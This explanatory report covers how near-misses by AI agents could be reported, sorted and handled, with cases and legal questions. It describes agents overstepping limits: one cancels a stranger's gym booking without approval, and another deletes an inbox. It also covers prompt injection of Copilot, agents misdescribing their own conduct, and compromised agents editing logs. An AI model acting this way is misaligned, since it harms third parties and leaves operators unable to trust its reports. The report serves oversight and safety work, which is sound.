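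Physical machines such as self-driving cars account for part of the imbalance, since a collision is more likely to make the news than a sudden stop. Kumar and colleagues' figures imply that 44 of the 92 records concern such machines, and that all but one of those involved harm. But the pattern also holds for agents built on generative AI, which acted in 38 of the safety failures, 34 of which caused harm.

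The low threshold for harm may also reduce the number of events classed as near-misses, because losing a place in a gym class could count as a real consequence even if the event narrowly avoided something much worse.

The registry has many harmless events of other kinds. Of its 285 disclosures and demonstrations, 280 involved no realised harm. Security researchers publish such findings because even a harmless attack can earn them a reputation and sometimes a bounty. An operator whose agent nearly emailed a tax return to a stranger gets no such reward for publishing. The near-miss also has no victim to complain, and a journalist would probably never hear of it.

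Other industries deliberately collect near-misses. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for doing this in AI. They also cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Companies with monitoring software still depend on people to notice many incidents, so a reporting channel for agents run at home will depend on them even more.

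Better records would also help developers test agents. Kumar and colleagues examined InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases in which an attacker hides an instruction in a tool's output. None of the cases tests whether an agent will do damage without an attacker. A trace from an operator's near-miss could give a developer the starting conditions for such a test.

### Why the registry cannot give failure rates

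The registry can't provide a failure rate because it doesn't record how many times agents ran. It includes only failures that became public, and it counts a campaign with thousands of victims as one record, the same as a single deleted database. Kumar and colleagues therefore warn against using it to rank companies or estimate the risk of running an agent.

The share of records that involve realised harm can change with the choice of sources, even if agents are no more dangerous. Generative agents acted in 336 of the records, and 81 of those (24%) involved realised harm. One security research website supplied 75 of the 336, none with realised harm. Excluding that website would raise the share to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources would raise it to 40%.

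A comparison by autonomy is just as misleading. Harm occurred in 54% of the records about fully autonomous agents and 8% of those about agents that needed approval for important actions. Approval steps may prevent most harm, but this difference is poor evidence for that because the second group contains only 25 records. Of those, 23 are disclosures or demonstrations, where harm is rare anyway, and the other two both involved harm.

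### The operator's name in the gym entry

The AI Incident Database also files the gym case under the name of the man whose agent caused it. Its *Andrew Bird* page lists one event, with Bird as the deployer. The database protects the person who lost the place on the waitlist by withholding their name, but the description it uses instead, "Gym member removed from waitlist by Andrew Bird's AI agent", includes Bird's name. The OECD's summary of the same case refers to Bird only as the agent's "owner".

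Bird had already written about the event under his own name, so the database revealed no secret. The entry's title includes "reportedly", and Atherton and McGregor stress that being implicated doesn't mean being at fault. Even so, a permanent public archive now has a page under his name about a gym booking that went wrong. An operator who has told nobody about a similar event may reasonably decide not to report it.

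The editors' advice to leave out unnecessary names concerns people who were harmed. A deployer is usually central to the event, and the guide tells editors to tag specific people or organisations as well as a general class when the sources support it. Someone who first published an account under a pseudonym, with no clues to their identity, would probably appear only as one of the "AI agent system deployers".

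The Agent Incident Registry has the same problem. According to its *Submit an incident* (2026), contributors can ask to be credited as "Anonymous", and their contact details stay private. But the record still links to a public source, which may name the operator.

### Public memory and private reports

These databases are most useful once an event is public. An operator can search them for similar cases before deciding a problem is unique. The AI Incident Database groups later reports under the original incident number and can add a company's response, so a reader who finds the failure may also find the fix. The Agent Incident Registry gives each record a permanent number and link, as CVE does for vulnerabilities, and never reuses the number.

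An operator with an embarrassing, unpublished near-miss needs someone to review it before anything becomes public. The operator may not know whether it matters, which company it concerns or whether the trace contains someone else's private emails. They may also want to stay anonymous. If a database requires a public source, they have to work all of this out alone and publish an account before an editor reads it.

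A confidential channel could complement the databases. It could take a private report, remove the operator's name and other identifying details, and publish a short account at a permanent web address. Database editors would then have the public source they require, though they should still describe the event as reported rather than established.

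## What a report form should ask

A form for private reports needs to be short enough for hobbyists to finish and detailed enough for readers to work out what the agent did. Before building FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems and found little agreement on what to ask. MITRE's form for AI incidents has 53 fields, while OpenAI's bug bounty form has seven. Only three of the 12 systems let reporters stay anonymous: Anthropic's, CERT/CC's and the AI Incident Database's.

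A longer form does not necessarily collect more kinds of information. MITRE's 53 fields cover 19 kinds, such as the time of the event or the people affected, while the OECD's 29 fields cover 21. The AI Incident Database's 19 fields cover nine. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the reporter has published the flaw or soon will, although people who receive reports told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know this because it affects how quickly they must act.

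### One event, four forms

Anthropic's form has 5 required fields, CERT/CC's has 13, CISA's has 18 to 20, and the AI Incident Database's has 7. An operator who reports the same flaw to all four therefore has to fill in 43 to 45 fields. FLARE-AI requires 6 and can prepare one report for all four. In its announcement of the system, MIT estimated that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more.

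The comparison somewhat overstates FLARE-AI's advantage. Many of the 43 fields repeat the same questions, so the operator can copy and paste the answers. Longpre and colleagues also acknowledge that some recipients will have to write back for more details. A shorter form does not change what each recipient accepts. Anthropic's bounty excludes model behaviour and the AI Incident Database requires a published source, so either could reject a near-miss report even if it was easy to submit.

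Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Security researchers tried early versions of the FLARE-AI form by reporting real flaws they had found. The researchers wanted a simple form, while the companies and coordinators that receive reports wanted more detail. As a compromise, FLARE-AI asks up to 30 questions but requires answers to only six.

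The experts came from universities, AI developers, incident databases, bounty platforms and similar bodies, and the list has no category for hobbyists. Some academics asked whether the form was for everyday users or for specialists, and the designers decided to serve both. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to determine whether FLARE-AI brings in more reports.

### How FLARE-AI works

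FLARE-AI has eight steps. In the first, the reporter answers yes or no to whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the site rejects the report and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime. The other two answers determine whether the report counts as a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard. They also determine which questions follow, so a person who sees no way for an attacker to use the flaw gets no questions about attackers.

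The second step asks for contact details and the affected system. Later steps collect the effects of the flaw, a description, any supporting files and the reporter's plans for publication. The six required items are the reporter's identifier, the system, the type of flaw, the description, the kinds of impact and the time. Longpre and colleagues describe contact information as optional, so a pseudonym may be enough as an identifier.

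The consultation led to several changes that should help amateurs. Reporters can point at a technical term to see its definition, and they can answer "unknown" if they can't identify the model. The designers changed "policy violations" to "potential policy violations" because the original label made reporters seem to admit wrongdoing.

The sorting questions suit near-misses less well. If Summer Yue had stopped her agent before it deleted anything, she would have answered "no" to the question about harm and probably to the one about bad intent. Her report would presumably have been classed as a hazard, the same category as a danger that someone had only imagined. But a near-miss shows that the failure is possible and leaves evidence to study. A form for operators could solve this by offering three answers to the question about harm: "yes", "no, but something happened that could have caused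 harm" and "no, I noticed a danger".

In the eighth step, the reporter downloads the report and chooses who should receive it. The report is in JSON-LD, a format that other programs can read. It labels each answer and can link it to related data, such as linking a model's name to the developer's page about it. FLARE-AI can also convert reports into the formats that bodies such as CERT/CC use. It suggests recipients based on the answers, but the reporter decides and may send the report to nobody. By default, the site doesn't store a copy.

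When the site opened in July 2026, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly, according to MIT. For the others, the site produced a list of suitable recipients and a file to download. An operator should therefore check which organisations the site sends the report to, and email the others the file with a summary in plain English.

### Why an agent failed

FLARE-AI's required answers would tell a reader which model was involved, but not necessarily what the operator had asked for or which tools the agent could use. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, explain why such details matter. They borrow from aviation and other industries, where investigators trace an accident back from someone's mistake to the conditions that made it likely. They divide the causes of an agent's failure into three kinds:

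- *System factors* are present wherever people use the agent. They include the model's training, its standing instructions and the "scaffolding", the code that connects the model to its tools.
- *Contextual factors* depend on the particular task. Examples are an ambiguous request, a tool with more access than the task needs, and a web page with hostile instructions.
- *Cognitive errors* are mistakes in handling the task. The agent may overlook something, misunderstand it, choose a bad course of action or carry out a good one badly.

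Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" for mistakes that an observer can see in the agent's behaviour, without assuming that agents think like people. In their model, system and contextual factors lead to a cognitive error, which leads to the incident.

Yue's case shows why it helps to separate the causes. The way OpenClaw shortened long conversations was a system factor, and the size of her real inbox was a contextual one. It is less clear that the model made a cognitive error, since it may have responded reasonably to text that no longer included her instruction to wait. To settle this, an investigator would need the text that OpenClaw sent to the model, because a copy of Yue's chat could still show the instruction.

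Different evidence helps identify different kinds of cause. The operator's prompts and the emails or web pages the agent read can reveal contextual factors. The scaffolding's logs and the developer's records of recent changes can reveal system factors. The model's replies, tool calls and written reasoning can help identify all three kinds. Settings such as the temperature, which controls how much the model's output varies, are mainly useful for re-running the event.

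Ezell and colleagues describe an investigation that lacked this evidence. Commands hidden in a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, reveal confidential data. Public information didn't show whether Copilot had failed to distinguish these commands from the user's requests, or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but outsiders couldn't judge how well the fix addressed the cause.

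### A longer list from 23 experts

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) presents a 17-element scheme for reporting attacks on agents, to which 23 experts contributed. Some elements match the evidence that Ezell and colleagues want, such as messages, reasoning and tool calls. Others cover how an attack spread, including what the agent read from or wrote to its memory, who delegated the task, and what several agents said to one another.

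The scheme records the autonomy that an agent's design allowed separately from the autonomy that the agent exercised during the incident, and it does the same for tools. A form for amateurs can simply ask "What could the agent do without asking you?" and "What did it do without asking you?" The answers would show whether an agent sent an email because its owner had turned off confirmation or because it had found a way around the confirmation step. The owner can fix the first problem by changing the setting, but someone else has to repair the software to fix the second.

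The scheme includes the authentication tokens that the agent used to log in to services, which are unsuitable for a form aimed at amateurs. A hobbyist who pastes a working token into the form may give whoever reads it access to an account. It is safer to ask which account the agent used and to warn people not to include passwords or keys.

Pustozerova and colleagues also recommend that standardised reports use broad categories instead of narrative text, because categories protect privacy better. This is sensible for published data, but hobbyists may not know the names of the categories. The form should ask them to describe what happened in their own words, and the people who run the channel should choose the category from that description. Pustozerova and colleagues don't specify which of the 17 elements a report must include, and most should be optional for an amateur.

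### What the operator and the company each have

Operators can usually find the following on their own computers:

- their instructions, in the exact words, and the agent's replies
- the tool calls and results that the framework logged
- the model's name, the framework's version and the installed tools and skills
- the permissions and confirmation settings at the time
- anything the agent saved in its memory
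- evidence of outside effects, such as a confirmation email.

The operator may also have to explain what the log means. If an agent controls a browser, the log may record only a click at a certain point on the page. The operator may remember that the button there was labeled "Confirm purchase".

A company that provides the model through an API may have information that the operator lacks:

- the exact version of the model and what changed in it recently
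- any reasoning that the model produced but the company did not pass on
- the results of the company's own safety filters
- how the company trained the model.

The company may also have its own copy of the requests, which staff can compare with the operator's log. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some customers have agreements under which the company stores nothing. A form should therefore ask for the time and any request IDs first, and let the operator submit those immediately and add the rest later.

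### The gym case on a short form

The form below has ten questions that a hobbyist could answer without knowing any security terms. Two come from ASD's description of Andrew Bird's case, in which ASD stressed that the user had not explicitly approved the cancellation and that the agent could not reverse it. "Known" means that the published accounts agree, though nearly all of them rely on Bird and on what his agent told him.

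| Question | Known | Guessed or disputed | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did you ask the agent to do? | Book a class, and later see whether it could move him up a waitlist | Whether he asked about the waitlist before the cancellation | His exact words |
| What did it do? | It told him that it had cancelled the first person's place | Whether the cancellation took effect | The command and the booking system's response |
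| When did this happen? | Before 10 August 2026 | On 30 April or in late July | The time and time zone |
| Which model and software did you use? | Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenClaw | Whether the agent used Anthropic's own API | The OpenClaw version and request IDs |
| Did you approve the action? | Not explicitly | Whether his question implied approval | The confirmation settings |
| Who was affected? | The person in first place | Whether the tests affected anyone else | Whether that person got the place back |
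| Could you undo it? | The agent said that it could not | Whether the gym could have done so | Any request to the gym to restore the place |
| What worse could have happened? | The agent could have cancelled more places | Whether this included every member's | The vendor's assessment |
| Did anyone try to manipulate the agent? | No account mentions an attacker | That nobody did | The web pages and messages that the agent read |
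| Who already knows? | The public, and apparently the vendor | Whether the email reached the right person | Any report to Anthropic or OpenClaw |

The command and the booking system's response are the most important missing items, because they could settle whether the stranger lost the place. Even the agent's message to Bird, as Willison (2026) quotes it, has an ellipsis in the middle. If Bird kept OpenClaw's transcripts, he could probably fill in most of the last column in under an hour.

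Whether Anthropic could help may depend on the disputed date. If the event happened on 30 April and the company still deleted ordinary records after 30 days, its copy was gone by the end of May, more than two months before the story became public. If the event happened in late July, Anthropic could still have had the record when reporters called.

The form does not ask why the agent cancelled the place. According to the OECD's machine-written summary, the agent acted "to move its owner up the waitlist". According to Men's Fitness, the agent reported that it had cancelled the reservation while testing the system. A reporter who has to choose between these explanations is guessing. It is better to record what the agent did and the reason it gave, and let someone with the trace look for the cause.

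### A report button in the agent's software

The framework could fill in much of this form automatically, because it has the settings, the tool list, the version numbers and the text it sent to the model. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers ask users for diagnostic information, as many other software makers already do. Several AI developers also asked Longpre and colleagues for a better way to identify a session than having reporters type in a number.

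A "Report a problem" button would save this information before the operator restarts the computer or changes a setting. The operator would then describe the event in their own words, remove private details and choose who should receive the report. The button would be particularly useful with local models, because no company has another copy of the information. It should also produce a file that the operator can send elsewhere, since the framework's maintainers may not be the right recipients, or may be responsible for the fault.

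The framework could also offer the form when something has probably gone wrong, such as after an emergency stop. A refused approval request is another possible sign, but people also refuse requests because they changed their minds or noticed a typo. If the form appeared after every refusal, most operators would soon turn it off. A small link that lets them mark the refusal as a near-miss would be less annoying.

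The button must be outside the agent's control. If the agent can press it or edit the report, anyone who takes over the agent can too.

### Letting the agent write the report

Bird's agent wrote the email to the booking software's vendor, and it probably explained the missing permission check better than most hobbyists could. An agent can also find request IDs in a log and translate "it cancelled somebody else's class" into terms a programmer can act on. An operator who would never finish a technical form might be willing to check one that an agent had drafted.

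The main objection is that the agent may misdescribe its own conduct, even without intent to deceive. Ezell and colleagues note that a model's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its answer. The agent may also have lost the relevant part of the conversation. If compaction removed an instruction, the agent's report may omit it, and the operator's complaint would then lack its most important fact.

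Even an accurate report can mislead by its tone. Bird's agent wrote that it had "tested" the cancel command, which sounds careful, but it ran the test on a stranger's booking. OODA Loop's *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot* quotes Bird's impression: "The bot was not malicious. It was helpful." Someone who skims a cheerful message about a successful test might not notice that it describes harm to another person.

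Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an agent programmed or compromised to hide malicious activity may manipulate the logs. This would be fairly easy on a home computer, where the agent can edit files with its owner's permissions. They also warn that attackers could get a reporting agent to disclose private information or add text that doesn't belong in the report. If a hostile web page caused the near-miss, it may still be in the conversation when the agent writes the report.

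An agent's draft is still useful if the report doesn't depend on it. The framework should attach the log directly, so that the agent cannot summarise or shorten it. The operator should write down what they asked for and what they saw *before* reading the draft, because people can easily mistake a fluent explanation for their own memory. A separate model without tools could then write the technical description from the log. Hostile text in the log could still mislead that model, but it could not send emails or change files.

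The finished report should label which parts came from the operator, the log or an AI model. If the agent uses an API, the API provider may be able to compare the log with its own records. If the model runs locally, readers have only the operator's copy, so they should look for similar reports or try to reproduce the event before treating the log as proof.

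## Triage: sorting, checking and forwarding reports

Once a report arrives, someone has to decide how urgent it is, how far to trust it and who else should see it. Software projects call this triage. Sidhu and colleagues note that AI has no standard classes for incidents, which may make one organisation's triage hard to compare with another's. The people running a channel for amateurs would have to write their own rules, including for reports from people who don't know which product failed.

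### Five decisions

An analyst could take each report through five questions and write down a result for each:

1. *Is harm still under way?* If so, the analyst tells the operator how to stop the agent and contacts anyone who can still prevent a loss. If not, the analyst records that the danger has passed.
2. *Can it happen to other people?* The result is a severity grade and a note of who is exposed, such as everyone who uses the same plug-in.
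3. *Is there enough evidence?* The result is a label for the strength of the evidence and, if something important is missing, a single request to the operator.
4. *Who can act?* The result is a list of recipients and a version of the report for each.
5. *Has someone reported it before?* The result is an existing case number or a new one.

The question about continuing harm comes first because the others can wait. An automatic reply with instructions for stopping an agent can go out at any hour, even if the staff are volunteers who read reports only on Saturdays.

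Nobody yet has a reliable way to tell whether a behaviour could affect other people. Pustozerova and colleagues list this as an open research problem for incidents involving agents. Until someone has tested the behaviour elsewhere, whoever sorts the reports should treat "unknown" as "yes".

Software can suggest who should receive a report, as the FLARE-AI site from Longpre and colleagues does. But a hobbyist may name only the model, so an analyst should also check whether the report needs to go to a plug-in author or an outside service.

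A program can search for duplicates as soon as a report arrives, but the analyst should not close a report just because it matches an earlier one. The second operator's agent may still be running, and duplicates can add facts. Wei and Heim describe an American database of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, in which air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that also came from other sources.

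### Grading what could have happened

Existing rules mostly rank incidents by the harm they did, a scale that leaves out near-misses. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the EU's AI Act sets reporting deadlines of two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for other serious incidents.

A channel for near-misses could grade each event twice on a scale like this one:

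- 0: no harm
- 1: minor harm to one person or a few, such as a lost booking
- 2: lasting loss of money, data or privacy for a few people, or minor harm to many
- 3: injury or death, or lasting loss for many people.

The actual grade covers what happened. The potential grade covers the worst likely result if one ordinary circumstance had been different, such as the operator being asleep. The report's severity is the higher of the two grades. If two reports have the same severity, the analyst starts with the one that came closer to harm. A report is urgent if harm is still happening, or if its severity is at least 2 and other people are exposed now.

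If reporters could change more than one circumstance when imagining what might have happened, they could turn almost any mistake into a catastrophe. Security projects know this problem well. LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, quotes the complaint that "every report is labeled critical". Daniel Stenberg founded curl, a free program for transferring data that has perhaps 30 billion installations. He explains in *a CVE dispute* (2026) that the project grades a fault without considering how people use curl, because its developers don't know. An operator's report has an advantage here because it starts from something a real person was doing.

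The gym case needs two grades because it contains two problems. The flaw in the booking software can harm only that software's customers, but an agent that tries out commands on strangers could do the same on any service it can reach.

| | Gym: the missing check | Gym: the test on a stranger | Inbox: the lost instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm under way? | Yes, until the stranger gets the place back or the class takes place | The same | No, Summer Yue stopped the agent |
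| Others exposed? | Members of other gyms with the same software | Users of any service with a similar hole | OpenClaw users with long conversations |
| Actual grade | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 to 2 |
| Potential grade | 2: many members lose bookings | 3: a clinic's patient misses treatment | 2: the whole inbox is gone |
| Evidence | The agent's message, which the vendor can check | The agent's message, until someone sees the trace | Yue's account, which others can test |
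| Who can act? | The vendor | Anthropic and OpenClaw | OpenClaw |
| Earlier reports to look for | Faults in the same software | Agents that experiment on real accounts | Instructions lost when software shortens a conversation |

The actual grades are uncertain because the accounts conflict over whether Andrew Bird's agent removed the stranger and how many emails Yue lost. Severity depends on the potential grade in all three columns, so an analyst can rank the reports before anyone settles these facts.

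Two analysts could still disagree about the clinic. One might object that it changes too much, since a medical booking system probably has better checks than a gym's. Accepting that objection would lower the grade from 3 to 2, but the report would still be urgent.

### How much a screen can save

Staff may not have time to study every report, so a program or a person skimming the reports has to pick out those that need a full review. Suppose a channel receives 1,000 reports a month, of which 30 are urgent. This first check catches 90% of the urgent reports and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It sends 124 reports on for full review, 27 urgent and 97 not, and misses three urgent ones.

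If a full review takes 45 minutes, reviewing 124 reports takes 93 hours, less than one full-time job. Reviewing all 1,000 would take 750 hours and need about five people.

About one in five of the flagged reports is urgent. That share depends heavily on how common urgent reports are, even if the screen stays equally accurate:

| Urgent reports per 1,000 | Flagged | Urgent among the flagged | Missed |
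|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 108 | 9 (8%) | 1 |
| 30 | 124 | 27 (22%) | 3 |
| 100 | 180 | 90 (50%) | 10 |
| 300 | 340 | 270 (79%) | 30 |

In the top row, 11 out of every 12 flagged reports are false alarms, and tired analysts may start to dismiss the real one too. Large numbers of junk reports have the same effect. If 4,000 worthless reports join the original 1,000, the screen flags 524, of which the same 27 are urgent. Reviewing them takes 393 hours, more than four times as long as without the junk.

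The three missed reports are hard to recover. A more sensitive screen might catch 29 of the 30 urgent reports but wrongly flag 30% of the others. Staff would then have 320 reports to review, and would spend another 147 hours to find two more urgent ones. Checking a random 50 of the 876 unflagged reports each month would turn up a missed one only about one month in six. Having a person glance at all 876 for two minutes each would take 29 hours, far less than the extra time the more sensitive screen requires.

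Urgent reports are probably rare. According to Stenberg, over 90% of submissions to curl in the last few years could quickly be judged less than "high" in severity. As of May 2026, the project's most recent "high" vulnerability dated from October 2023. Then, on 15 September, a researcher at Anthropic reported one that could let a malicious server run code on a user's computer. The team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. That release also fixed 21 less serious vulnerabilities, none of which had required a change of schedule.

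### The flood at curl

Such a flood can arrive and change quickly, as it did in curl's reporting channel. Between April 2019 and January 2026, the project paid researchers more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. When Stenberg closed the bounty, he reported that over 15% of submissions in earlier years were real, but that the share fell below 5% in 2025. Many of the others were "AI slop", plausible text generated by a language model about faults that did not exist.

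Stenberg (2025) reports in *Daniel's week* that twelve submissions arrived through the bug bounty platform HackerOne in one December week, and none was confirmed as a vulnerability. A week later, Stenberg complained about a 736-line report. A model can write such a report in seconds, but a volunteer may need hours to disprove it.

The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April slop was no longer a problem and the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had returned to 15% or 16%. But reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, almost all with signs of AI use, and the staff now had too many good ones. In May more than one report arrived each day, and Stenberg was spending nearly all his working time on them.

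The end of the bounty may not be the only reason quality improved. HackerOne's figures showed no comparable surge at other open-source projects with bounties, including Ruby and Rails, so money alone doesn't explain the slop. AI models also improved over the same months. *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examined 120,918 bug reports from 101 projects and found a similar improvement. Among reports that involved AI and on which maintainers reached a verdict, the share they confirmed rose by about five percentage points a quarter.

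Liu and colleagues found AI involvement in 8.3% of bug reports from July to September 2026, far below Stenberg's "almost every" report. They looked at all bugs, not only security faults. They could count AI only where the discussion mentioned or suggested it, so the true share is probably higher.

Other projects have also struggled. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) cites a press report in which Linux creator Linus Torvalds calls the Linux security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because of duplicate AI reports. Liu and colleagues add that HackerOne and Google suspended some of their channels.

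In July curl accepted no vulnerability reports. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, writes that colleagues were rested, no emergencies arose and no paying customers complained. He could not yet say whether attackers had benefited. In October the project moved less serious vulnerabilities to its public issue tracker, where outsiders can help assess them.

### Strict or light entry

Strict entry rules protect people like Stenberg. OpenClaw demands the exact lines of code at fault, and curl asks for a reproducer, a small program that triggers the fault. There is evidence for such rules. Liu and colleagues found that reports were more likely to be valid when the reporter had used AI to reproduce or diagnose a problem, but not when AI had only helped with the writing.

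In the same study, when maintainers ruled on reports without adequate steps for reproduction, they still confirmed about 45% of them. These were ordinary bugs in popular software, and nobody has comparable figures for agents. Still, a channel that rejected every such report could lose many real events, most of them probably reported by amateurs.

Banning AI-written reports would also exclude people who report problems they met while using the software. About 70% of the AI-assisted reports in the study began like this, which is how a hobbyist finds a near-miss. A ban is hard to enforce. According to LWN, curl added a question about AI use to its form, and people stopped admitting to it after three or four reports. People the project banned could open a new account the next day.

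Staff also cannot assume that a polished report is accurate. Liu and colleagues rated 51% of AI-involved reports as highly complete, against 34% of the rest, but found no significant difference in how often maintainers confirmed the two groups. A screen based on headings and technical vocabulary would rank a fluent fabrication above a genuine report that says "it went mad and cancelled someone's class".

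An entry fee would deter junk reports, but Stenberg rejected the idea because international payments and refunds create work, and because a fee would put off some people with real findings. Requiring an established account would also put off some of these people, since most people who report to curl have never done so before, and a hobbyist may need a channel only once.

Light entry with automated screening is therefore the better choice for amateurs, under a few conditions:

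- The operator writes the opening paragraph without AI. Stenberg asks the same of security researchers, as a test of whether they understand their own report.
- The agent's software attaches the log where it can.
- Each account may send only a few reports a week, which hardly affects a hobbyist but slows down someone who sends hundreds.
- The screen decides the order in which people read the reports and never rejects one.
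- The channel pays nothing for reports.

The screen also needs testing on reports written by amateurs. If the screen is a language model, it should have no tools and return only a category, because reports may contain hostile text. Someone could still word a false report to reach the top of the queue, but a person would then read it.

Light entry requirements burden staff with work that strict rules leave to the reporter. If the queue keeps growing, staff should announce a pause on all reports except those of continuing harm, as curl did for a month, so that urgent reports don't sit unread among the others.

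### Events that nobody can reproduce

A software maintainer can reasonably close a report after failing to reproduce the fault. With agents, a failed attempt proves little, so the analyst should keep the report and label its evidence:

- *account only*: the operator's description, perhaps with the agent's messages
- *trace supplied*: a log that fits the description
- *corroborated*: support from someone else's records, such as the vendor's
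- *reproduced*: the same behaviour in a test.

How much evidence the channel needs should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. If an analyst asks the gym's vendor to check who may cancel a booking, and Bird's agent made up the incident, a programmer loses a few minutes, so an account is enough evidence for that request. The channel should have corroboration or a successful test before it publicly names a product as dangerous.

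OpenClaw's developers could test Yue's explanation without her emails. They could give an agent the instruction to wait, fill a test inbox until the software shortens the conversation, and check whether the instruction is still in the text sent to the model. The gym agent's choice is harder to reproduce because it depends on how the model responds.

Several reports of the same behaviour can make up for a failed test if they describe separate events. Stenberg sees very detailed duplicate reports that people could not have written independently without AI. Two operators who ask the same model what went wrong may likewise get the same wrong explanation. An analyst should therefore compare the times, tool calls and request IDs, and count two reports as two events only if those differ.

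### False and malicious reports

Many people who send false reports believe them. Liu and colleagues found that maintainers rejected 24% of AI-written reproducers, compared with 5% of the others. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg went through 45 findings from a careful company's AI scanner and confirmed five as vulnerabilities. Another 36 were ordinary bugs. One finding had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Staff should therefore label any suggested fix as a suggestion when they forward it, and keep it separate from what the operator saw.

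In January curl promised to ban and publicly ridicule anyone who submitted slop. That may be fair to someone hunting for rewards, but a report from an operator whose agent has confidently misdescribed its own mistake would look much the same. A channel for amateurs should close a mistaken report with a short explanation and block people only if they repeatedly or obviously make things up.

Deliberately false reports need more care. A plug-in developer might invent a near-miss to discredit a rival plug-in, or an operator might order an attack and then blame the agent. The trace should contain the operator's order, which would often reveal the lie, but operators can edit logs on their own computers. If a report accuses an identifiable person or a small project, the analyst should ask for their side before telling anyone who doesn't need to act on the report.

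A report can also contain an attack on whoever opens it. Staff should run a reporter's code only on an isolated machine and treat links and attachments as hostile. Longpre and colleagues warn that people could abuse a system for distributing reports if it lacks access controls. A person should approve each report before it is forwarded, because one false submission might otherwise reach dozens of companies.

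### Details that would help an attacker

The detail a vendor most needs from a report may also be the most useful to a criminal. In the gym case, that detail is the exact cancel command, which the vendor needs to find the security flaw. Anthropic and OpenClaw need to see that the agent tried a command on a real person without asking, but they can study this without the names of the gym and the vendor. Other operators need only a warning that agents may experiment on live accounts, which the channel can publish at once.

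For some behaviour, a precise warning would also show people how to cause the harm. An example is a sentence on a web page that reliably makes agents delete files. The public version of that report should name the affected software and a way to limit the damage, such as turning on confirmation for deletions, but leave out the sentence until the developers have responded.

Stenberg accepts that handling curl's lesser faults in public gives attackers slightly more time to exploit them. In return, outsiders can examine the code, improve the repair and look for related mistakes. The trade-off is much worse for a gym's booking service, because outsiders can't repair its private code and early publication would mainly help people who want to cancel other members' classes. The channel should keep details of such a flaw private until the vendor has fixed it or a deadline like CERT/CC's has passed.

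Keeping a flaw secret also delays attackers less than it used to, because they can search for the same flaw with the same AI tools. When the curl project announces a fix, researchers immediately use AI to look for similar mistakes. Readers of the gym story learned which check may be missing, and they could try other booking systems. Warning the makers of those systems shortly before publication would help.

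Longpre and colleagues point out that a central collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers, which is one reason FLARE-AI stores no reports by default. A channel that does triage has to store them, at least for a while. It can keep the dangerous details separate from the rest of the report, show them only to the analyst on the case and delete them after the repair. Notifications should contain only a case number. Stenberg complained that GitHub's private reporting system emailed the full text of each report to the maintainers, who could not turn this off.

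## Confidentiality, anonymity and legal risk

Stored reports are evidence about the people who sent them. An operator who reports that their agent got into someone else's system may be describing a crime, so a cautious lawyer might advise them to say nothing. Whether it was a crime depends largely on what the operator intended, and courts have barely begun to consider that question in cases involving agents.

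### Whose intent counts

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and obtains information. A related clause covers people who intentionally get in without authorisation and recklessly cause damage. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) notes that no court has ruled on how to measure intent when an AI system is the intruder. The nearest precedent it offers is the Morris case of 1991, in which an appeal court upheld Morris's conviction after his self-replicating program spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. His case differs from Andrew Bird's because Morris wrote his program to get into other people's machines, while Bird had asked for a gym class.

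On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, whose browser includes an assistant that can shop for its user. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity and receives instructions, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The court called the assistant a tool and held that the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers.

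That helps software companies more than hobbyists. OpenClaw often connects to websites from the operator's own computer, so the same reasoning would probably make the operator the person who accessed the gym's system. The access would be a crime only if it were also intentional and unauthorised, and the judges were wary of criminalising people who merely use an AI browser. The law firm Shumaker stresses that the judges set no general rule for attributing an agent's acts to a person. Website owners can still sue for breach of their terms of service.

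Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), published shortly before the ruling, distinguishes three situations. Someone who tells an agent to hack is in much the same legal position as someone who hacks by hand. If the operator gave a vague goal to an agent with known hacking skills, a court may ask whether the break-in was foreseeable and whether the operator deliberately avoided learning how the agent worked. If nobody could have expected the act, criminal intent is hard to prove. Intent is easier to prove if the operator had ignored earlier warnings, disabled safety controls or knowingly granted excessive permissions.

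Bird's request to book a class belongs in the last group. If he asked about moving up the waitlist before the cancellation, that question is closer to the vague goal, so the disputed order of events could also matter in court.

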